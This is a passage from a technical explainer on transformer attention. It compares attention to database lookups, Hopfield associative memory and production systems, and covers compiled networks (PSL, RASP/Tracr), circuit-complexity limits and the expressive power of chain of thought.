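Here $F$ is the sum of the values at Faye's tokens, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, and $F'$ is the sum of those exponentiated scores. $G$, $G'$, $X$ and $X'$ are the same sums for the other two people's tokens. The head takes only $d+1$ numbers from the list of professions, the $d$ in $F$ and the one in $F'$. With $H$ heads, this comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits.

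A layer with the original transformer's eight heads of 64 numbers can take in 8,320 bits at 16 bits per number, so the limit applies from about 860 people. A layer of Llama-3.1 70B has 64 heads of 128 numbers, which raises this to about 10,000. Beyond the limit, the proof guarantees a minimum error rate on random lists. For the Llama layer and 20,000 people, at least 18% of answers would be wrong. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third, but the real error rate may be much higher because a weighted sum of values is a poor way to encode a list.

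The underlying problem is that a head has to form its query before it has the information that the mother is Helen. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies even to a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. In a one-layer model, the query at that token contains no information about "Einstein". *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) derives a similar limit outside attention, for a single layer of a state-space model, a type of recurrent network.

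A second layer removes this obstacle. The first can bring "Helen" to the position of "John", and the second can use it to look up "doctor". One might expect a chain of $k$ lookups to need $k$ layers, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that far fewer are enough for a chain version of the induction-head task. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so one step gives "b". The "b" before that one was followed by "c", so two steps give "c". Their construction needs

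$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 6 layers for 16 steps and 11 for 1,000.

The saving comes from doing lookups at all positions at once. Each position first looks up the position one step back in its chain. It then copies the result stored there, which takes it two steps back. Repeating this takes it four steps back, then eight. Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers managed up to 4 steps, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. The attention patterns of the trained models closely matched the intermediate results in the proof.

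Doubling is possible here because each step leads to an earlier position, which the causal mask leaves accessible. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a different chain, with as many functions as the model has layers, is hard to compute for decoder-only transformers of any fixed depth. This is consistent with the result of Sanford and colleagues because the tasks differ and the causal mask can prevent shortcuts like doubling when information arrives in an inconvenient order.

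Writing "Helen" as an intermediate answer also helps. But a model with only one layer must write at least $k$ tokens to follow Sanford and colleagues' chain of $k$ steps, unless the model is very wide.

A database can carry out as many joins as a query requires, while a transformer is limited by its fixed number of layers for each token. A join also returns every matching row, so if John's mother has two professions, a database lists both, whereas an attention head blends them. Comparing whole tables is harder still. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies idealised transformers whose rules carry over to inputs of any length. In these transformers, the amount of information the first half of a text can pass to the second is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, which is too little to check whether the two halves are identical.

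### Recall from an incomplete cue

Researchers also compare attention with associative memory, in which a damaged or incomplete pattern can recall the whole. According to *GatedFWA* (2025), the central property of associative memory is that a query close to a stored key returns something close to that key's value. The classic example is the Hopfield network, from 1982. It starts from a cue and repeatedly updates it, ideally until it settles on the most similar stored pattern.

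Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, developed a version whose update is

$$\xi_{\text{new}}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the cue, the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the network chooses between them. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and learned matrices for queries, keys and values, this is the attention formula.

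Suppose a network with $\beta=1$ stores these three patterns and receives a copy of the first with an error in the last place:

| | Numbers | Match score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + + + + + + + + | 6 | 0.965 |
| Pattern 2 | + + + + − − − − | 2 | 0.018 |
| Pattern 3 | + + − − + + − − | 2 | 0.018 |
| Cue | + + + + + + + − | | |

Each plus stands for 1 and each minus for −1. The last number of the output is $0.965-0.018-0.018$, or about 0.93. One update has therefore almost completely corrected the error, whereas a database searching for an exact match would have found nothing.

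A Hopfield network retrieves the right pattern if that pattern is well separated from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues proved a bound on the retrieval error that shrinks exponentially with this separation but grows with the number of stored patterns, much as attention becomes diluted in a longer text. When several patterns resemble each other, the network can settle on an average of them, and when none stands out, it settles near the average of all. They also found that transformer heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while those in higher layers average over a subset. Retrieving a single entry, as a database does, is therefore only one of the things heads do.

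Associative memory explains why models confuse similar items. Bob's old and new cities have similar keys, so a query for one partly retrieves the other. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) relates attention to psychological theories in which people forget because a cue fails to retrieve a memory that still exists, as when a word is on the tip of the tongue. These theories fit the n-back and updating experiments, in which probes could often read information that the model failed to use.

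Attention differs from a Hopfield network in some ways. An attention head makes one update and passes the result on, while a Hopfield network can keep updating until its state stops changing. A head's values can differ from its keys, so it can return "Rome" for "Bob", where a Hopfield network would return a cleaner version of "Bob". *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) adds that softmax prevents Hopfield networks from settling exactly on a stored pattern, and shows that sparse alternatives to softmax allow it.

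The comparison with animal memory also has limits. In animals, a learned response that has been suppressed can return after a while. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) looked for such recovery in linear attention, a variant without softmax that stores everything in one matrix, and found none. Adding unrelated entries later either left the response to a cue unchanged or weakened it.

### What the database comparison predicts

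Like a database, a transformer can store arbitrary pairs as soon as it reads them and find any of them later. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested this with 16 random pairs followed by three cues. Any pair could be cued, so the models had to keep all 16. A small transformer answered every cue correctly. Mamba, a state-space model of similar size, reached 97.8% accuracy, and the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, got 0.5%, which is chance level.

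The advantage of keeping separate entries becomes clearer with more pairs. In Brösamle's experiments, both softmax models and models with exact lookups could store many associations, but Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a fixed-size state, failed when there were too many. We would expect the same of an associative memory that keeps its patterns separately, so the softmax models' success doesn't show that their lookups are exact.

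Comparing attention to a database hides the errors attention can make when a search has no match. A database with no record of where Carol lives returns no rows, but a softmax head must distribute all of its attention even if the text never mentions her city, so it returns a weighted average of the value vectors that are available. Heads can learn to attend to a token that contributes almost nothing, as induction heads do when they find no match, but the attention formula doesn't guarantee this. A model that hasn't learned to do so may answer with another person's city, with no sign that the answer is wrong.

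Row order also matters in a prompt, though it doesn't in Codd's relational model. The language models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied tracked position only imprecisely in the middle of a list of 20 groups, so moving a fact could make it harder to find.

Codd also expected users to be able to search a table in any direction, so they could use the same table to find both what Ann loves and who loves pie. To find who loves pie, a decoder-only transformer relies on the reflexive mechanism, a reference from "pie" back to "Ann" that it has to learn in training.

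## How far a transformer resembles a production system

A production system is a program made of condition-action rules, called productions, that read and change a shared working memory. The rules determine which fact to look up next and what to do with it, which a database alone does not do. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) traces the idea to Emil Post, who in 1943 described logical systems as rules by which one string of symbols "produces" another.

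The program works in cycles. In each cycle, it compares the rules' conditions with working memory, chooses a rule whose condition holds, and carries out its action. Suppose working memory contains the problem 47 + 38, with the ones column marked as current, and the program has three rules:

- Adding: if the current column has digits but no sum, add them and any carry, and store the sum.
- Carrying: if the sum is 10 or more, subtract 10 from it and store a carry for the next column.
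- Writing: if the column has a sum, write it down and make the next column current.

In the first cycle, only the adding rule matches, and it stores 15. In the second, the carrying rule and the writing rule both match. The writing rule would put 15 below the ones column, so the program needs a way to choose between them, called conflict resolution. A common policy is to prefer the rule with the more specific condition, here the carrying rule. It leaves a sum of 5, which the writing rule writes down in the third cycle. Two more cycles produce the 8, and the program stops because no rule matches.

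Several leading theories of human thought are production systems. In John Anderson's ACT-R, one rule fires at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. If several rules match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest estimated usefulness, with some random variation. In Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed, all matching rules fire in parallel, but many of them only propose or rate possible steps. A separate procedure then selects one step. If the ratings don't single one out, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the tie.

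### Swap as a set of rules

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024)
presents a production system for completing patterns and translates it into the weights of a transformer. Its main example is a task called Swap, in which Q starts a question and A starts an answer. One prompt gives "Q B C V D E" as an example question and "A D E V B C" as its answer. The prompt then gives a new question, "Q F G V J K L", and ends with an A for the network to continue. The example answer exchanges the strings on either side of V, so the right continuation is "J K L V F G". This is harder than the ABA task because the strings vary in length.

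The rules are in a language called PSL (Production System Language). Each symbol in the prompt has its own cell with a set of variables. At first, these contain little more than the symbol and its position. A parsing program of 24 rules then fills in the region that the symbol belongs to, its field (its role in the pattern) and whether it comes first in that field. The result for this prompt is:

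| Region | Symbols | Fields in order |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Q, B C, V, D E | start, field 1, divider, field 2 |
| Example answer | A, D E, V, B C | start, field 2, divider, field 1 |
| New question | Q, F G, V, J K L | start, field 1, divider, field 2 |
| New answer | A | start |

One parsing rule makes V a divider because it occurs in both questions. Another gives "B" the same field in the example answer as in the example question. A third assigns fields in the new question based on those in the example question, so "F" belongs to field 1, like "B", because both follow the same divider.

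Seven more rules write the answer. The rule for continuing a field is

$$s_{\text{prev}}[n]=s[N],\;\; r_{\text{prev}}[n]=\text{new question},\;\; d[n]=1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; s[N]:=s[n],\;\; f[N]:=f[n],\;\; e[N]:=1$$

$N$ is the current cell and $n$ is any cell that meets the condition. The letters $s$, $r$ and $f$ stand for symbol, region and field, "prev" is the cell before $n$, and $d=1$ means that $n$ is not the first cell in its field. The rule does what an induction head does. If the current symbol also occurs in the new question, and the next symbol there is in the same field, the rule copies that next symbol.

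If this rule finds no match, two others start the next field. The first searches the example answer to find out which field comes next, and the second looks up the beginning of that field in the new question. Together, the rules produce the answer as follows:

| Current symbol | Found in the example answer | Found in the new question | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Field 2 follows the start | Field 2 begins with J | J |
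| J | | K follows J | K |
| K | | L follows K | L |
| L | The divider follows field 2 | The divider is V | V |
| V | Field 1 follows the divider | Field 1 begins with F | F |
| F | | G follows F | G |

PSL has no conflict resolution. The rules run in a fixed order, and the variable $e$ keeps them from interfering. The continuing rule sets $e$ to 1, and the rules for starting a field require it to be 0.

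### Translating the rules into attention

Smolensky and colleagues translated the program in two stages. The first compiler turns each rule into instructions for a machine whose queries, keys and values are symbolic rather than numerical. The rule's condition becomes a query and a key, and its action becomes a value. For example, when J is the current symbol, its cell has the query "previous symbol J, previous region new question, not first in its field". The cell containing K has a matching key, and its value is "symbol K, field 2, $e=1$".

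A second compiler turns these instructions into the weights of a Discrete-Attention-only Transformer. Each variable gets its own section of the residual stream, with one number for each possible value. The number for the current value is 1 and the others are 0. The dot product of a query and a key is therefore the number of variables whose values match. The query at J sets three variables, so the network divides the dot product by three and accepts only a result of exactly 1. The cell containing K scores 3/3. The cell containing L scores 2/3 because its previous symbol is K, so it gets no attention. If several cells match perfectly, the network normally uses the leftmost, and if none does, the current cell stays unchanged.

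The network also replaces old values. Suppose the section for symbols contains (1, 0, 0), the value for J, and the network needs to replace it with (0, 1, 0), the value for K. The network doubles the new value and adds it to the old one, which gives (1, 2, 0), then sets the largest number to 1 and the others to 0. The result is (0, 1, 0), the value for K alone.

The compiled network answered every prompt correctly in four sets of 1,000. A transformer that learned the task from about 280,000 training prompts did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts:

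| Network | Familiar kinds of prompts | New symbols | Longer strings | More strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, attention only | 99.9% | 0.7% | 71.2% | 33.5% |
| Compiled from rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new symbols were pairs of letters that had appeared in training only in very simple prompts. The trained network had evidently learned to swap particular symbols rather than strings in general. Large pretrained models do better with unfamiliar tokens, as Llama's results on ABA show. But no model that Smolensky and colleagues tested in 2024, including GPT-4, got more than 75% of these problems right.

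The compiled network's perfect scores rely on features that ordinary language models don't have. Each new cell inherits the previous cell's whole state, including its field and region, whereas a language model passes on only the chosen token and recovers everything else through attention. One parsing rule looks ahead in the text, and some groups of layers repeat until nothing changes. The prompts also have to avoid ambiguity. For a problem about fractions, Smolensky and colleagues used a different symbol for each bracket, because no symbol could appear in two fields of the same region.

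### Simulating any computer

PSL can express far more than Swap. Smolensky and colleagues proved it is Turing universal, meaning it can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a head at one place on the tape, and a table of instructions. An instruction might be to write X, change to state 1 and move right if the machine is in state 0 and the head is on B.

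In the proof, each cell of the network represents one place on the tape. PSL carries out the instruction in four steps, using five rules because moving left and moving right need separate ones:

1. The cell with the head replaces B with X, changes its state to 1 and marks itself "moving right".
2. The cell to its right finds this mark, takes over the head and copies the new state.
3. The old cell removes its mark.
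4. All other cells copy the new state.

The network keeps applying its rules until none matches. In a second version, the instruction table is in the prompt instead of the weights, so the same five layers, repeated as often as necessary, can run any Turing machine.

The proof relies on the exact matching described above, on attention in both directions, and on layers that can repeat any number of times. A standard decoder-only transformer lacks all three. The tape must also be able to grow without limit, but the compiled network needs a separate number in its residual stream for every position, so any given network can hold only a limited tape.

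Even with these assumptions, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Smolensky and colleagues say explicitly that they study what such networks can compute, not what they can learn. They don't claim that GPT-4 contains their rules.

### RASP, Tracr and programs recovered from trained networks

RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, describes transformer computations as operations on whole sequences instead of rules for individual cells. Its "select" operation determines which positions attend to which, "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions, and element-by-element operations correspond to MLP layers. A RASP program that reverses "abcde", for example, needs two layers. It first has every position average a sequence that is 1 at the first letter and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.2, and its reciprocal gives the length, 5. Subtracting each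 position and 1 from the length gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, the positions to copy from.

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the algorithm in a compiled network is known in advance, researchers can check whether their interpretability methods find it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one benchmark of 121 RASP programs and another of 86. Tracr stores each operation's result in its own part of the residual stream, whereas PSL overwrites variables in place. This makes RASP closer to how transformers normally work and PSL closer to a production system.

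Recovering a program from a network that has learned its own solution is harder. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) made this easier by training transformers under constraints that guarantee a translation into Python. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with ordinary small transformers instead. They first rewrote the whole network as a program in a RASP dialect. The translation is exact if the network's layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, but the program can be enormous. They then removed every part that had little effect on the output and, where possible, replaced learned matrices with simple operations such as "same token" or "previous position". They counted the result as a success if it gave the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

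The first program translated from a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines, and the final program had three. A network that copies strings without repeated tokens contains the two steps of an induction head. A network that sorts numbers selects the smallest number larger than the current one.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks that still worked on the longer inputs were much more likely to yield a short program:

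| Kind of task | Worked on longer inputs | Program recovered | Failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Simple formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that some trained transformers contain short programs. The method found no program in five networks that handled longer inputs, either because they have no short one or because the method missed it. Huang and colleagues have not tried the method on language models. They think a language model as a whole is unlikely to be a simple program, but it might contain some. The recovered programs aren't production systems, because they carry out a fixed series of operations and don't search for a matching rule.

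### Matching, choosing and writing

The correspondence between a rule and an attention head depends on features that the compiled network has and trained models lack:

| Feature | Classic production system | Network compiled from PSL | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching conditions | A condition holds or it doesn't | Only perfect matches count | Every earlier position gets some weight |
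| Choosing a rule | Conflict resolution | Fixed order and blocking variables | No separate step; outputs add up |
| Firing | One rule at a time, or several in parallel | One rule per layer, at all positions | All heads in a layer, at all positions |
| Writing and deleting | Rules add, replace and delete items | New values replace old ones | Layers add to the residual stream; the cache only grows |
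| Number of cycles | As many as the task needs | Some layers repeat until a condition holds | A fixed number of layers per token |

In the Swap example, L's cell matched the query on two of the three variables, and K's cell matched on all three. If an ordinary head used these counts as its match scores, L's cell would get 37% as much weight as K's. A partly satisfied condition therefore has a partial effect, as it does in the absence rules that Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found in GPT-2.

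When two heads favour different answers, both add their output to the residual stream without the transformer first choosing between them, and the larger contribution usually determines the answer. In GPT-2 small, some heads raise the logit of "Mary" while others lower it in the same sentence. A later layer can perform a kind of conflict resolution by cancelling one contribution, but the architecture doesn't require it. Smolensky and colleagues suggest that if a network had several heads per layer, a programmer could avoid conflicts by putting incompatible rules in different layers, but a transformer that learns its weights through training has no programmer to separate them.

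A layer is like one cycle of Soar in that many rules can act on the same memory at once. But a production system has the same rules available in every cycle, while each layer of a transformer has its own heads and MLP. If a model can look up birthplaces only in its tenth layer, it can't look up the birthplace of someone whose name it works out in the twentieth, unless it writes the name out first.

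### What fixed depth rules out

A production system can keep running for as long as its rules match, but a transformer produces each token after a fixed number of layers. Researchers study the consequences by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

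*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Log precision means the number of bits in each internal number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For example, about 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. The paper attributes the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions in parallel, which also makes them fast to train. Other equally parallel designs would probably have similar limits.

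If TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as most researchers believe, no such transformer can follow every finite automaton through inputs of any length. This limit applies to tracking five cups as they are swapped, but not three. With five cups, for any fixed number of layers, some sequence of swaps would be too long for the model to track without writing out intermediate steps. Under similar assumptions, a transformer can't always determine whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets.

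### What written steps add

A chain of thought lets the model run all its layers again for each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. For an input of $n$ tokens and a chain of thought of $t(n)$ tokens, they proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

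$\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with that many written tokens. It includes everything a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps and nothing that would require more than about $t(n)+\log n$ places on its tape. The number of written tokens therefore matters a great deal:

| Length of the chain of thought | What it makes possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
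| None | | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | No known reasoning problem | Problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | Following any finite automaton | Context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Every problem solvable in polynomial time | Exactly those problems |

A model with a linear chain of thought can follow the cups by writing down the new order after each swap. A model can solve the street problem with about $n^2$ tokens for a description of $n$ tokens, which would be a million for a description of 1,000.

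To prove the lower bound, Merrill and Sabharwal make each token the transformer writes record one step of a Turing machine. The machine can overwrite its tape, but the transformer can't change tokens it has already written, so to find the symbol currently under the machine's head, it has to work out where the head is and look up what the machine last wrote there.

An attention head can add up the head's moves only as an average. If the head is at place 3, this average is 3/10 after ten tokens and 3/20 after twenty, so the same place looks different at different times. The proof solves this with a function called the layer-norm hash:

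$$\phi(x,y)=\mathrm{layer\_norm}(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)$$

The model builds a vector from the average, 1 divided by the number of tokens, and the negatives of both, and layer normalisation rescales this vector to length 1. After ten tokens, the first two values are 0.3 and 0.1, and after twenty they are 0.15 and 0.05. Both pairs produce the same rescaled vector, (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 only if they represent the same place.

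The vectors for places 3 and 4 have a dot product of 0.997, however, so ordinary softmax would give them almost equal weight unless the scores were greatly scaled up. The proof therefore uses saturated attention, which divides all the weight among the positions with the highest score. It also assumes log precision, heads that can't attend to their own position, and a modified layer normalisation that can act on selected parts of the residual stream. Of these four assumptions, the upper bounds need only log precision.

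*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also finds that a linear number of written steps is enough to simulate any finite automaton. With polynomially many steps, the transformers it studies can solve a larger class of problems than those solvable in polynomial time, because the class allows a different circuit for each input length.

Repeating layers is another way to add serial steps, as in the compiled network. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that runs its layers in a loop can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as the chain has steps. The intermediate results stay in internal vectors and don't have to be words.

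*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such proofs, notes that small modelling choices, such as how layer normalisation is treated, can drastically change what a transformer can compute. The theory also allows inputs of any length, while a real context window has a fixed size. The limits therefore describe how the number of layers or written steps needed grows with the problem, not the length at which a particular model will fail. The positive results also don't guarantee that a trained model will use its written steps correctly.

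### The model and the agent around it

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions in its output, such as searching files or running code. "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" compares language models with production systems at the level of the whole agent, treating the model as a source of productions. Given a text X, the model returns X followed by a continuation Y, which amounts to the rule "X → X Y". The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The surrounding software supplies the memory and the control cycle.

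An agent resembles ACT-R or Soar much more closely than a model alone does. The agent's software can ask the model for several proposals and choose one, a form of conflict resolution. It can leave an outdated line out of the next prompt, so the model never sees the old value. It can also keep calling the model until the task is finished. For Guo and colleagues' logs of 2,048 moves between 16 slots, for example, an agent could keep a table of the slots and update it after each move.

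The cycle makes long tasks possible but not reliable. If the model got each update right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the final table would be entirely correct in only about 13% of runs. (Ordinary code could apply these particular moves without any errors, and then the model would only have to write the code.)

The "rules" also differ from those in ACT-R. Their condition is the entire prompt, and nobody can list them, inspect one, or change one without affecting others. An agent's clear cycle is evidence about its software, but it is little evidence about whether the model inside works the same way.

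### Looking for productions in trained models

The comparison is most useful as a source of hypotheses about individual mechanisms. Researchers can use a production to predict where a head should attend, which variables should appear in its queries and keys, and what its values should change. Smolensky and colleagues propose testing their rules in trained models this way. They also note that the binding IDs Feng and Steinhardt discovered closely resemble the region labels in PSL. Yang and colleagues' retrieval heads also fit the pattern, since their queries represent a role and their values represent the token that fills it.

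The transformers that Smolensky and colleagues trained on their pattern tasks had far fewer layers than the compiled network, so we should not expect to find one rule per layer. Any rules they learned must share layers or combine several steps. Removing a head is also a less decisive test than deleting a line from a PSL program, because backup heads may take over its function.
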